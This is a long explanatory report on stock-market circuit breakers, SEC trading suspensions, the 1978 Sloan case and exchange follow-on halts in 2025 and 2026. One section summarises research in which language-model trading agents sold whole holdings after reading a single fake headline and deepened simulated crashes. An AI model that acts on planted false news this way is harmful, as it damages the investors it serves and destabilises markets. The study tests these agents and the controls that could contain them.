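If the American rule in March 2020 had closed the market for the day at a 9 per cent fall, two points beyond the first level, the same gap as in China, trading would have ended early on three of the four days, assuming prices had followed the same path. One of those days was 18 March, when the index fell almost 10 per cent before recovering to finish 5.2 per cent down. This rough calculation probably understates the damage, because a closure that near would have given traders another reason to sell.

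The gap explains why China's halts turned into closures, but not why the index fell 5 per cent twice in four days. Part of the reason may be that 5 per cent was too low a threshold. Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, told Vereckey that China needed a wider band than the United States because its market was already more volatile. Fear of the first halt may also have contributed, and Jian and colleagues looked for evidence of this.

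A study of second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures from 18 December 2015 to 7 January 2016 found that price jumps, especially downward ones, became more likely as the index approached a threshold for a halt. Demand for immediate trades rose, but the supply of orders to meet it did not. In a period without the breaker, when the index also moved far enough to have caused a halt, distance from the threshold had no significant effect on jumps. This comparison makes the study better evidence of a magnet effect than a correlation between falling prices and volatility would be.

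Other results from Jian and colleagues fit the theory less well. The chance that the next price move would be downward stayed about the same near a threshold. Volatility did too, although Chen and colleagues expected it to rise. Jian and colleagues deliberately excluded jumps from their volatility measure, so the two sets of findings may conflict less than they seem to. They also reported no major economic news during the four days of the breaker. Their case against the breaker depends partly on that judgement, because bad news could have caused the selling without the breaker.

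An index-based breaker may also spread selling from one share to another. If a few large companies pull the index down towards a halt, people holding unrelated shares have a reason to sell too. Liu studied two groups of Chinese shares in the six minutes between the reopening and the final closure on 4 January. A 1 per cent move in one group tended to be followed three seconds later by a 0.78 per cent move in the other. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined both days on which the breaker tripped and concluded that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed its adjustment to new information.

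### What researchers found in March 2020

The four American halts of March 2020 gave researchers far more data on individual trades than they had from 1997. A World Federation of Exchanges press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, summarised one of the resulting studies, which compared trading before and after each halt in shares from the bottom of the S&P 500 and similar companies just outside it. On average, returns became steadier after trading resumed, selling pressure eased and prices reflected information better. Just before a halt, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading, the opposite of a magnet effect.

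The shares outside the index behaved much like those inside it, so the federation's researchers concluded that index funds had not added to the effects of the halts. But they also found that dealers and other traders who stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a pause in a single share.

The federation represents exchanges, which designed the breaker and had an interest in finding that it worked. The before-and-after method also tends to make halts look more effective than they are. A breaker stops trading at one of the worst moments of the day, and conditions often improve after an extreme moment whether or not anyone intervenes. Similarly, a patient who sees a doctor when a cold is at its worst will usually feel better a few days later, even if the medicine does nothing.

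Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, used a difference-in-differences method intended to deal with this problem. It measures how much one group changes after an event and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period. If volatility falls by five units after a halt and by four in the comparison group, the estimated effect of the halt is a fall of one unit. The method works only if the comparison group shows what would have happened without the halt, and such a group is hard to find for a market-wide breaker because it stops trading in every American share at once.

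Using records of individual trades and quotes, Li and Yao found that, immediately after trading reopened, the halts increased volatility and widened the gap between the prices at which people offered to buy and to sell. But the halts also increased trading volume and, in particular, brought in buyers for the shares that had fallen most. Li and Yao concluded that the halts had helped to stabilise the market despite these initial effects. The designers had hoped in 1988 that buyers would return, and this could happen even while prices are still volatile.

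The federation's evidence of restraint before the halts is weaker than it looks, because three of the four halts came soon after the opening. The main session had been open for less than ten minutes in total before those three, and many shares had not yet opened, so traders who feared a halt had hardly any time to rush to trade. Any rush would have taken place overnight, when S&P 500 futures had already hit their own 5 per cent limit. Researchers could watch the market approach the threshold at length only on 18 March, when prices slid for about two hours before the halt.

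Although the data cover thousands of shares, they include only four halts. The shares fell together in response to the same news, so they were closer to four observations than to thousands. All four halts also came from a single crisis, at the same trigger level, while governments and central banks were announcing emergency measures. Researchers had no similar American crash, under the same rules but without halts, to compare them with. Data from other countries help only a little, as *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers just nine breaker events from six countries in March 2020.

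Commenting on research into the March 2020 halts, the finance economist Spatt (2023) asked whether unusual events such as COVID should weigh so heavily in the design of a breaker. The next crash may have a different cause and move at a different speed. The pandemic was a real economic shock that no 15-minute pause could undo. Chen told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction as it approached the threshold, and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts. But the exchanges' working group believed the halts had calmed trading. Four halts from one crisis cannot settle that disagreement, although they make it hard to argue that a 15-minute halt at 7 per cent causes a collapse like China's.

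### When the traders are language models

Most of this research assumes that a pause gives people time to think, but automated traders may use it differently. Gillet, Ligot and Veryzhenko (2024), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality in High Frequency Markets*, studied firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second and normally supply much of a market's buying and selling. Around a circuit breaker, these firms stopped playing that role and traded more aggressively in the direction prices were already moving. Other types of trader began the recovery.

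Some investors now hand trading decisions to agents built on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The American broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts using such agents by September 2026. That month, Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested how three such models would manage a holding in one company. All three sold the whole holding after reading a single fake headline. They did the same when given the fake press release that, in 2000, wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes.

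Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents that followed these decisions into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within a single decision cycle. In a separate test with no fake news, the researchers simulated a crash the size of the one in May 2010. Adding 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened it from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent.

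The simulated exchange used limit up-limit down, the American system of price bands for individual shares. The system did not start a pause in any of the 300 runs with the fake headline. A plausible reason is that a pause that starts only after the price has stayed at a limit is too slow for a crash caused by one burst of orders. Two other controls did work. One automatically froze an agent's orders without needing a decision from the language model. The other capped the agent's losses at a fixed limit that the model could not override. The investor or broker running the agent would operate either kind of control, which an exchange could not easily supply.

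These results concern pauses in a single share, so they do not show that the market-wide breaker would miss a crash across the S&P 500. A fake headline about one company would be unlikely to move the index by 7 per cent. The results also do not test the magnet effect, because the agents sold in response to news or falling prices, not to avoid a halt. A simulated crowd that always sells its entire holding at once is an extreme case, although the three models did behave that way when tested.

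The simulations raise doubts about what a pause would achieve if many traders relied on similar models. A halt helps when somebody uses the time to reach a different view. Wang and Saxena cite research on a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Agents that read the same false headline with the same few models might reach the same decision after a 15-minute halt. A pause would help them only if it lasted long enough for someone to correct the story and the agents then checked for a correction. None of the 15 academic designs for trading agents that Wang and Saxena reviewed included both a record of where a story came from and a check against other sources.

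### Thresholds, spacing and length

The evidence best supports setting the first threshold well beyond an ordinary bad day's fall. Triggers of about 4.5 per cent in the United States in 1997 and 5 per cent in China in 2016 both halted trading and then led to early closures. After March 2020, the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group considered lowering the first American threshold to 5 per cent, but rejected the idea because of these earlier problems with low triggers. Chen and colleagues warn that counting how often prices fell 5 per cent before a breaker existed will underestimate how often it will trip, because the old prices contain no magnet effect. Regulators who rely on such counts could easily set the threshold too low. The same problem could affect any trigger that people can anticipate, including one for AI development.

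A high threshold also has a drawback, because it can let prices fall further. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) simulated a thousand artificial traders dealing in a share worth 10,000 while a long run of mistaken sell orders pushed its price down. With a breaker set to trip when the price fell 100 within a set period, the total fall averaged 315. With the trigger at 500, it averaged 1,061. At 1,000 the breaker never tripped, because the price never dropped that much within the period, and the total fall was 2,054.

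The tightest trigger looks best on those numbers, but the simulation left out the magnet effect because its artificial traders never anticipated a halt. The mistaken orders also ran out while trading was stopped, so waiting was enough to remove the cause of the fall. Mizuta and Yagi confined their conclusions to mistaken orders in individual shares. If real news had caused the fall, the cause would remain when trading resumed.

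The right threshold therefore depends on why prices are falling. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare a falling share market to a bank run, in which people sell because they expect others to sell. In their analysis, the best threshold depends on how likely buyers are to be scarce now and later, and in some conditions a market is better off without a breaker. Chen would like regulators to look for direct signs of disorder as well as falling prices. A computer can measure some of these signs, so the decision need not be left to an official. In 1992, for example, the economist Madhavan proposed a trigger based on trading volume and the gap between buying and selling prices. Madhavan also wanted the market to switch to periodic auctions during a disturbance, which would slow trading without stopping it.

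The case for wide spacing rests on fewer events, but they are consistent. When the two thresholds were 2 or 2.6 percentage points apart, the first halt was followed by an early closure on all three days it was triggered. No early closure followed on any of the four days in March 2020 when the first halt was triggered with a gap of 6 points. There may be a safe minimum gap between those figures, which probably varies with market volatility. The response at the second threshold also matters, because another 15-minute halt, as in the American rule, gives borrowers less reason to rush to sell than a closure for the rest of the day.

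There is even less evidence about how the length of a halt matters. The model of Chen and colleagues suggests that longer closures cause more selling beforehand, but if a halt is meant to let buyers return, it must give them enough time to find money and send orders. Since 1988 American exchanges have set the first halt at various lengths between 15 minutes and an hour, but they changed the thresholds over the same years, so the effects of length are hard to separate. The best opportunity to isolate them came from halts in single shares in London in July and August 2011, which were followed by auctions of different lengths. *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (2014) used these differences and found that the halts brought little benefit to the halted share but limited the spread of disruption to other shares.

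## The SEC's ten-day suspension and the orders that ran for years

A market-wide circuit breaker is triggered at a published threshold, whereas an SEC trading suspension covers a single security and depends on the commissioners' judgement. For more than thirty years, the commissioners acted as though they could renew a suspension each time its ten-day limit ran out, and they kept one in place for 13 years. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled the practice unlawful in 1978, in a case argued by Samuel Sloan, a former broker who was not a lawyer and owned 13 shares in a suspended company.

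### What the statute allows

The current text of section 12(k)(1)(A) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the law that created the SEC, lets the commission suspend trading in a security whenever, "in its opinion", the public interest and investor protection call for it. The commissioners need not find that anyone has broken the law or that the share price has moved. Scott and Moolenaar relied on this existing authority in their request about Chinese companies, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group.

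A suspension is a summary order, so the SEC does not have to give the company notice or a hearing. The order covers a single security, and no broker, dealer or exchange member may carry out a trade in it or encourage anyone to buy or sell it. Even a shareholder who is not suspected of anything therefore has no practical way to sell. Judge Robert Anderson (1976), in *Sloan v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, compared the effect to a court injunction against selling. The SEC cannot suspend trading in "exempted" securities, such as federal government bonds.

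A suspension can last up to ten business days. Until 1990 the limit was ten calendar days. Apotheca's suspension in July 2019 lasted 15 calendar days because two weekends and Independence Day did not count. The statute has no procedure for extending such a suspension, although the same subsection sets out how the SEC can extend its market-wide emergency orders.

The SEC can impose a suspension without a hearing, and anyone harmed by it has 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals to review it. The judges consider only the information the SEC had when it issued the order. They cannot put the order on hold until a panel has given notice, held a hearing and found that the SEC acted arbitrarily, abused its discretion or otherwise broke the law.

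Section 12(j) of the same act gives the SEC a slower remedy, which became central to the argument over renewals.

| | Trading suspension, section 12(k)(1)(A) | Suspending or revoking registration, section 12(j) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The SEC's opinion that the public interest and investor protection require it | A finding, on the record, that the company broke the act or its rules |
| Process beforehand | None | Notice and an opportunity for a hearing |
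| Securities covered | Any, apart from exempted ones | Registered securities only |
| Longest duration | Ten business days | Twelve months, or permanent if the SEC revokes the registration |

### How one order became a series

The original power, in section 19(a)(4) of the 1934 act, covered only securities listed on an exchange. The SEC did not use it for about a decade, then began issuing suspensions and, from 1944, renewing some of them as they expired. No one The New Republic interviewed for its account of the Sloan case could explain why the renewals had started.

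The SEC rarely suspended trading at first. A 1969 study cited by The New Republic counted about one suspension a year from 1944 to 1960, then 14 in 1966, 29 in 1967 and 41 in 1968. *An Investigation of S. E. C. Trading Suspensions* put the average for 1959 to 1979 at about 60 a year, which implies a steep rise in the 1970s unless the two studies counted differently. Only about eight of these a year involved securities on the New York or American stock exchanges.

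The SEC announced its renewals openly and in almost identical words. In a news digest, the SEC (1961) reported that it had suspended trading in Apex Minerals "for a further ten-day period", from 28 October to 6 November. The SEC (1963) used the same phrase for the Continental Vending Machine Corporation that September, and the SEC (1965) was still using it for Continental two years later. Continental's suspension was the one that lasted 13 years, or about 475 consecutive ten-day orders.

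No written rule governed the renewals. Harvey Pitt, the SEC's general counsel, described the routine to the Supreme Court in March 1978, according to the transcript of the first day's argument in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Samuel H. Sloan* (1978). Staff who wanted a suspension to continue sent the commissioners a memorandum, and the commissioners voted. One justice asked whether the staff could just report that last week's information was still true. Pitt replied that the commission wanted something new "at some point", but not necessarily every ten days. About 20 securities a year went through consecutive suspensions.

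In 1963 the SEC asked Congress to extend its power to suspend trading to shares traded over the counter. In one paragraph of a 30-page report to a House subcommittee, the SEC explained that it issued another suspension when it reviewed a case and decided that one was necessary. A Senate committee wrote in its own report that it "accepts this interpretation", but warned that long suspensions could be hard on shareholders and said it expected the SEC to use restraint. Congress extended the power to over-the-counter shares in 1964 and left the words "not exceeding ten days" unchanged.

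On 4 June 1975, Congress merged the exchange and over-the-counter powers into section 12(k) and strengthened the slower remedy in section 12(j), so that suspending a security's registration would also stop brokers from trading it. The Senate committee wrote that it expected the SEC to use section 12(j), "rather than its ten-day suspension power, in cases of extended duration". When Congress made the amendment, the SEC was five weeks into a new series of orders against a Canadian mining company, and another 33 orders in that series took effect afterwards.

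### Canadian Javelin and the man with 13 shares

Canadian Javelin was controlled by John Doyle, a financier with an iron ore project in Labrador and, later, a copper project in Panama. SEC staff called the company a "chronic violator" in their reports. On 29 November 1973 the SEC suspended trading in its shares, apparently because the company had issued false and misleading press releases. The SEC renewed the order every ten days until 26 January 1975, almost fourteen months later.

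Trading resumed for three months. On 29 April 1975 the SEC suspended the shares again, after learning that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police were investigating possible price manipulation on American and Canadian exchanges. This time it issued 37 consecutive orders, which halted trading for 370 days, until 2 May 1976.

Sloan ran a small brokerage in New York and had bet heavily against Canadian Javelin. According to The New Republic, he was short 33,400 shares when the first series began. He had flown to Panama that year posing as an investor, and had written to the SEC to dispute the company's claims about its copper. A suspension is a problem for a short seller even when he is right about the company, because he cannot buy the shares he needs to return.

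Sloan later told the justices that the SEC had counted his undelivered Canadian Javelin shares against his firm's capital, then barred him from the industry for life partly because the firm had too little capital. The court of appeals had upheld the bar in 1976 for a different reason. Anderson wrote that either of two court injunctions over Sloan's record-keeping, capital and price quotations was enough to justify it.

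Sloan first challenged the suspensions in a federal trial court in 1974 and lost, according to the U.S. Supreme Court transcript. He then petitioned the federal court of appeals in New York. In 1975 the judges dismissed most of his case as frivolous, but they took seriously the question of whether the SEC could keep "tacking" one ten-day order on to another. As far as they knew, no court had ever considered it. They could not decide it on the record they had, according to the Second Circuit's *Samuel H. Sloan v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (1975), so on 15 October they sent Sloan to the hearing the SEC had offered him.

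Sloan never got one. The SEC rejected his first request because he had not sworn to its contents or drafted it properly. He filed a sworn version on 11 March 1976, and the SEC refused it on 21 April. He went back to court on 23 April, and the last suspension ran out on 2 May. The SEC then argued that the case was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide.

The court of appeals ruled for Sloan in November 1976 and told the SEC to immediately stop tacking suspensions together. The SEC appealed to the Supreme Court, where Sloan represented himself. According to the Court's transcript, he told the justices on the second day of argument that the SEC had suspended trading for 370 days without a hearing, although section 12(j) would have allowed only a year even with a hearing. He said he was sure Congress could not have intended that.

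### Why the case survived the orders

Courts normally decline to rule on an order that has ended, and applying that rule strictly would have put the SEC's practice beyond review. The U.S. Supreme Court applied an exception for disputes "capable of repetition, yet evading review". Sloan could use it only if the orders were too short to litigate fully before they ended and he could reasonably be expected to face the same thing again.

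Nobody disputed the first condition, since a series of orders might be over in 20 days. On the second, the SEC said it saw no reason to suspend Canadian Javelin again now that investors knew the facts. It admitted that it might suspend another of Sloan's securities, but said the court could not judge how likely that was without knowing how many he owned. Sloan said he owned 150, and that 12 of them had already been suspended consecutively.

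The court did not need the calculation, because Canadian Javelin had "a history of sailing close to the wind", as Justice William Rehnquist wrote, and Sloan apparently still owned the shares. His other holdings made a repeat even more likely. The ruling let one small shareholder challenge the whole practice, but it did not help anyone who had wanted to sell during the 370 days.

### What the court took "ten days" to mean

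The statute allowed the SEC to suspend trading "for a period not exceeding ten days". The SEC read this as a limit on each order, so it could issue a new order for another ten days. The U.S. Supreme Court called this "not an impossible" reading, but held that the words more naturally limited the total time the SEC could suspend trading over any one set of circumstances.

Rehnquist compared the suspension power with other powers in the act. Wherever Congress had allowed a longer restriction, it had required notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The closest parallel was a former rule that let the SEC postpone a broker's registration for 15 days on its own authority, and continue the postponement only after notice and a hearing. Congress had evidently known how to attach an extension to a short summary power. It had not done so for the suspension power, and the court would not add an extension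 itself, especially one without a hearing.

On this reading, the ten days still gave the SEC time to prepare another action, such as a request for a court injunction or a case for suspending the registration under section 12(j). If the SEC could renew a summary suspension indefinitely, it would have little reason to do the harder work of proving a case.

Pitt proposed that courts should stop the SEC from suspending trading when it abused its discretion, and said that 36 consecutive orders "might" be an abuse. He told the justices that the SEC would not have appealed if the lower court had ruled against it on that ground. The disagreement was therefore over whether the power should have a fixed limit or a flexible one that judges applied case by case.

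A flexible limit can allow for investigations of different lengths, but Pitt would not say how many days were too many. Each new order would also have required a new judgement about facts that the SEC had not published, and Sloan had needed three lawsuits to win a ruling on the question. A fixed limit is cruder, but a shareholder can show that the SEC has exceeded it by counting the days.

### Four arguments for renewal

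To defend its reading, the SEC argued that if it suspended trading over one fraud and found a second, unrelated fraud 30 days later, it could surely suspend trading again. If it found the second fraud just as the first order was expiring, it could surely issue the next order immediately. Nothing in the statute required new evidence, so the SEC concluded that it could issue consecutive orders over the first fraud alone. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the last step. Even if the SEC could act again when it discovered a new threat, it did not follow that it could do so without discovering one.

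The SEC's practical argument was stronger. An injunction takes time and evidence to obtain, and it binds only the people manipulating a share, so everyone else can keep trading it. Section 12(j) applies only when the company itself has broken the rules, and the alleged manipulators in the second series were people around the company. Sloan conceded that section 12(j) did not fit. Pitt said that if the SEC could not renew a suspension, it would have to let a suspected manipulation continue after the ten days until it had enough evidence for a judge.

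Rehnquist answered that Congress had weighed the public interest against the burden on private parties and settled on ten days. The SEC had also been able to go to court while suspending Canadian Javelin. It sued the company and some of its principals when the first series began, and approved a suit against the managers during the second. Pitt had largely agreed that the aim of the suspensions was to inform investors, and one justice had then asked whether the SEC needed a year to write a press release. If that was the aim, the SEC could publish what it knew on the tenth day and let investors decide for themselves.

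These alternatives did not cover every case. Publishing a suspicion does not stop a manipulator, and Justice Harry Blackmun, in a separate opinion, listed several situations in which section 12(j) did not apply, including unregistered securities and wrongdoing by someone other than the company. The majority accepted that the SEC might sometimes lack a satisfactory remedy, but said that only Congress could give it the power to suspend trading for longer.

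The SEC also pointed out that it had read the statute the same way since 1944, and courts often defer to an agency's settled reading of the law it administers. The court replied that the SEC had kept issuing renewals but had apparently never explained in any detail why the statute allowed them. Quoting an earlier case, Rehnquist wrote that no agency may "bootstrap itself" into new powers by repeatedly violating its mandate.

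Finally, the SEC said that Congress had approved the practice. Pitt cited annual reports going back to 1946, discussions with oversight committees in 1959 and 1960, and the Senate committee's acceptance of renewals before the 1964 amendment. This argument divided the justices. Rehnquist saw a few isolated statements in thousands of pages of documents, made while Congress was considering a different question, and thought that the Senate's 1975 report had undercut them. Blackmun believed that Congress had known about the practice and accepted it. He would have left the SEC some room for successive orders in an emergency, for instance when ten days were too few to warn the public about a suspected manipulation.

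Even so, Blackmun agreed that the SEC had gone too far with Canadian Javelin, and all nine justices ruled against the agency. Pitt later told The New Republic that he had privately advised the SEC that its reading was tenuous at best.

### Orders without reasons

Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, agreed with the result but complained that the majority had hidden how badly the SEC had behaved. He pointed to the 13-year suspension, which Pitt had explained as a favour to a bankruptcy court. The court's officers had asked the SEC to keep trading closed while they reorganised the company, and Pitt said the SEC would not do the same again. Brennan called the 13-year suspension an extreme example, but found many other suspensions in the record that had lasted most of a year. He thought even a one-year suspension without notice or a hearing plainly violated due process,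 the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The majority decided the case on the statute alone and left the constitutional question open.

Brennan was most troubled by the lack of reasons. All but one of the public notices for Canadian Javelin merely repeated the statute, saying that a suspension appeared to be required in the public interest and for the protection of investors. The exception came after Sloan filed his sworn petition. Sloan obtained staff memoranda under the Freedom of Information Act, but their recommendations were blacked out. At least one memorandum was dated after the order it supported. When the SEC finally agreed to consider a hearing, it required Sloan to swear to his reasons for thinking its undisclosed conclusions wrong. Brennan called this "obscurantism run riot".

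The justices had also pressed Pitt about an order dated 25 December 1975. Sloan had noticed that it was missing from the SEC's list, which showed 36 orders instead of 37. According to the U.S. Supreme Court transcript, Pitt first said that the commissioners had been in their offices on Christmas Day, then that they had probably voted three or four days earlier. He said that at least three of the five commissioners had to approve every order and that the agency kept minutes of their votes. None of those minutes were in the court record, so the justices could not check how carefully anyone had considered the 25th order in the series.

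The court limited suspensions to ten days for a single set of circumstances. Brennan feared that this ruling would "have no force" unless the SEC began stating its reasons. Shareholders who see only the same stock wording in each order cannot tell whether a second suspension rests on new circumstances, or therefore whether the SEC has broken the rule.

### A second order on new facts

The court did not decide whether the SEC could issue a second suspension immediately after the first if something new had happened. Rehnquist assumed for the sake of argument that it could. Brennan said that the question remained open, and that he would view such orders with great disfavour unless the SEC explained each one.

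Sloan wanted a stricter rule, under which the SEC could never issue two suspensions in a row, even for different reasons. He argued that an agency that gave no reasons could always say it had found a new one. But he accepted that the SEC could suspend a share in January and again in March over the same facts. When a justice asked how March differed from 13 January, the day after the January suspension ended, Sloan could only appeal to what Congress had intended. The court's rule avoids this difficulty. If trading can stop for at most ten days over one set of circumstances, a gap should not entitle the SEC to another ten.

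The court's rule is hard to apply because someone must decide what counts as new. Suppose the SEC suspends trading in a company's stock over a false press release and discovers on the ninth day that the same director issued another false one a month earlier. That could be a second fraud or more evidence of the first, and an agency that wants more time has an incentive to call it a second fraud.

Pitt made a similar argument about Canadian Javelin, telling the justices that the second series had three separate grounds: the suspected manipulation, a change of management and a late annual report. Sloan replied that the management changed on 6 March 1976, after 32 of the 37 orders, and that the report became overdue on 31 March, after 34. Pitt conceded that the suspension had been mainly about manipulation. Rehnquist doubted that a change of management could justify a suspension by itself, and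 added that even three good reasons would account for only three of the 37 orders.

Chief Justice Warren Burger joined the majority only nine days before the ruling. He ended his note to Rehnquist, Burger (1978), by observing that the matter was "now up to" Congress. When Congress rewrote section 12(k) in 1990, it changed the limit from ten days to ten business days but still gave the SEC no power to renew a single-security suspension. The SEC's *Trading Suspensions* page now gives the limit as ten trading days, although an exchange can keep a share halted for longer under its own rules.

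## What happens when a ten-day suspension ends

When an SEC suspension ends, trading the share is legal again, but shareholders may still be unable to sell for months or years. Over-the-counter dealers must meet a regulatory requirement before they can quote a price again. Since September 2025, the exchanges have also used their own rules to keep trading halted in nearly every listed share that the SEC suspended.

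### Why over-the-counter quotes do not return by themselves

Over-the-counter trading depends on market makers, the dealers who publish prices at which they will buy and sell a share. Under the SEC's Rule 15c2-11, a dealer must review information about a company, including its line of business, latest balance sheet and profit and loss statement, before quoting its shares. FINRA's Rule 6432 requires the dealer to file Form 211 to show that it has done this review.

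Dealers can skip this review for a share that already has regular quotes, under the "piggyback" exception. The exception lapses if quotes stop for more than four business days in a row, as the SEC explained in its *Order Requesting Additional Briefs* (2024). A full-length suspension stops quotes for ten business days, so it always ends the exception. The share can then remain unquoted without any further decision by the SEC.

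A dealer must then volunteer to file the form and certify that the company's information is accurate in all material respects, often just after the SEC has publicly questioned that information. Once the share regains the exception, competing dealers can quote it without doing the same work. Securities Lawyer 101, a legal website, reports that few market makers will accept the liability and that few suspended companies return to normal trading, but it gives no figures.

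In the meantime, investors can still trade if they approach a broker unprompted. The SEC warns that trading without current information about the company can be very risky.

### Nano Magic's four-year petition

Nano Magic, a small Michigan company that makes cleaning products, had seven market makers when the SEC (2020) suspended trading in its shares from 1 to 14 May 2020. The SEC cited circulating claims that the company had patented a disinfectant that killed the coronavirus, and the company's own statement about its role in fighting COVID-19. In the weeks before the suspension, the average closing price had risen 218 per cent, to just over two dollars.

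The company said that strangers had posted the patent claim on internet message boards and that its own statement was accurate. The SEC's enforcement lawyers replied that false information can mislead the public no matter who spreads it. On that view, a company can lose the market for its shares without having done anything wrong.

Nano Magic petitioned the SEC on 6 May, while the suspension was still in force, and asked for a quick decision. According to the SEC's *Initial Decision on Equal Access to Justice Act Application* (2025), by its chief administrative law judge, Dean Metry, the SEC took no action on the petition for more than a year after the last briefs arrived, then asked whether the expired order was still causing any harm. Nano Magic answered that its shares could trade only in the "grey" market, with no market makers or public quotes.

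In February 2022 the company asked a federal appeals court to order the SEC to rule. While the request was pending, the SEC disclosed that the information it had in 2020 included a Nano Magic director's sale of shares at a profit. The company replied that the seller was the director's brother, who was not on the board. The court denied the request that June, accepting the SEC's assurance that it expected to decide "in the coming months", but the SEC took another 27 months to decide.

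FINRA processed a Form 211 for Nano Magic's shares on 8 March 2023, almost three years after the ten-day order expired. In October 2024 the SEC granted the company's petition and cancelled the suspension retroactively, without giving reasons. Brokers were already quoting the shares again by then, so the company gained little from winning. Metry wrote that Nano Magic would presumably have recovered the piggyback exception automatically if the SEC had cancelled the order before 2023.

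Metry nevertheless refused to award the company its legal costs, because the statute covers only formal hearings and the SEC can decide a petition like this without one. He added that the case raised "serious questions" about a process that offered no meaningful relief for four years. In its *Order Granting Petition for Review and Scheduling Briefs* (2025), the SEC agreed to review the refusal of costs. Few companies with about a dozen employees would fight for that long, so Nano Magic's case may be unusual mainly in how well it is documented.

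### The follow-on halts of 2025 and 2026

Trading has not resumed automatically for the listed companies that the SEC began suspending in September 2025, even though an SEC bulletin tells investors that shares on a national exchange "will resume trading automatically" when a suspension ends.

By late February 2026 the SEC had suspended trading in 14 companies based in Asia, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026). The first two were QMMM Holdings, a Hong Kong advertising company, and Smart Digital Group. In nearly every case Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange had imposed a follow-on halt, which begins when the suspension ends and has no fixed expiry. Earlier SEC leaders had also suspended shares promoted on social media, but those shares traded over the counter.

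The total was still 14 on 27 April, and none of the shares had resumed trading, according to Cooley's *What Foreign Issuers Should Know About SEC Trading Suspensions* (2026), a law firm's guide for foreign companies. Six of the companies were run from Hong Kong or mainland China and five from Singapore, while the other three had their head offices in Japan, Malaysia and Indonesia. Each had gone public within the previous two years and raised between $5 million and $15 million. The SEC's orders were nearly identical, and in most of them it blamed "unknown persons" for recommending the shares on social media. All 14 companies denied involvement.

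QMMM listed on Nasdaq in July 2024 at $4 a share. In early summer 2025 the price was about $1, and by 8 September it had reached $11. The next day the company announced a move into cryptocurrency and the price rose past $300, according to Securities Lawyer 101 (2025). It had fallen to $119.40 when the SEC suspended trading at 4 a.m. on Monday 29 September.

The suspension expired at 11:59 p.m. on Friday 10 October. Nasdaq's halt began on Saturday 11 October, so the shares did not trade in between. Nasdaq said in its announcements of these halts that trading would not resume until the company had "fully satisfied Nasdaq's request for additional information". Nasdaq decides when a company has met that condition. A company that does not know who promoted its shares may be unable to meet it.

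Nasdaq (2026) announced on 17 June that it would delist QMMM a week later unless the company appealed. It relied on a new rule, IM-5101-4, which lets it delist a company whose shares the SEC has previously suspended if Nasdaq judges that doing so is appropriate and in the public interest. Nasdaq had proposed the rule on 20 February, and Lofchie (2026), in *SEC Extends Review of Nasdaq Delisting Proposal*, gave 4 June as the SEC's deadline for acting on it. According to Cooley, Nasdaq intended to use the rule even when it could not tell whether the company was involved in the suspicious trading.

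QMMM (2026) said on 23 June that it would appeal. It also disclosed that Nasdaq had a second ground for delisting, an overdue annual report. By then QMMM's shareholders had been unable to trade their shares on Nasdaq for almost nine months.

### Whether the exchanges are extending the SEC's orders

One reading is that exchanges are doing their own job when they keep a share halted after the SEC's suspension ends. A share that rises from $11 to more than $300 in under three weeks on the strength of a press release and anonymous tips is a plausible target of manipulation. Ten business days are unlikely to be enough to trace the people responsible, especially if they are abroad. If Nasdaq reopened the share before anyone had found them, they could sell to new buyers, who might trust the share more because Nasdaq listed it. Companies accept an exchange's rules when they list, and the statute's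 ten-day limit applies to the SEC, not to exchanges.

The other reading is that the SEC has found a way around the Supreme Court's 1978 ban on renewing a suspension over the same circumstances. If an exchange imposes its own halt on day eleven, trading stays stopped without the SEC having to prove anything. The commissioners at least had to vote on each of the 37 consecutive orders against Canadian Javelin, whereas the exchange's halt continues without any further decision.

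The evidence that the SEC and Nasdaq are working together is circumstantial. Tejal Shah, a former associate director in the SEC's New York office who worked on a similar suspension there, told Bloomberg Government that the timing of the halts suggested coordination behind the scenes. Shah had since joined Cooley and co-wrote its guide for foreign companies. The SEC and Nasdaq declined to comment. TipRanks' *QMMM Holdings Faces SEC Trading Suspension Amid Investigation* summarises a company filing that mentions a request, apparently from Nasdaq, on 30 September, the second day of the suspension.

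Timing alone cannot settle the matter. Suspension orders are public and include their end dates, so an exchange acting independently could start its inquiries on the second day and its halt on the eleventh. It would have no reason to halt trading sooner, because the SEC had already stopped it. But QMMM's price had been moving strangely for almost three weeks before the SEC acted, and Nasdaq imposed its open-ended halt only afterwards. Messages between the SEC and Nasdaq would be much better evidence than dates.

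The SEC may not need to ask for a halt. It approves the exchanges' rules and can punish exchanges for being too lax. *Nasdaq to pay $8 mln to settle US SEC charges over microcap* (Prentice, Heavey and Jackson, 2026) reports that the SEC announced an $8 million penalty against Nasdaq on 4 December 2026. The SEC alleged that Nasdaq had broken its own listing rules when it reviewed more than 50 small companies it had identified as being at high risk of volatile trading. Nasdaq admitted no wrongdoing and said the dispute was over how much discretion one of its rules allowed. An exchange in that position would take a considerable risk by reopening trading in a share that the SEC had just called potentially manipulated.

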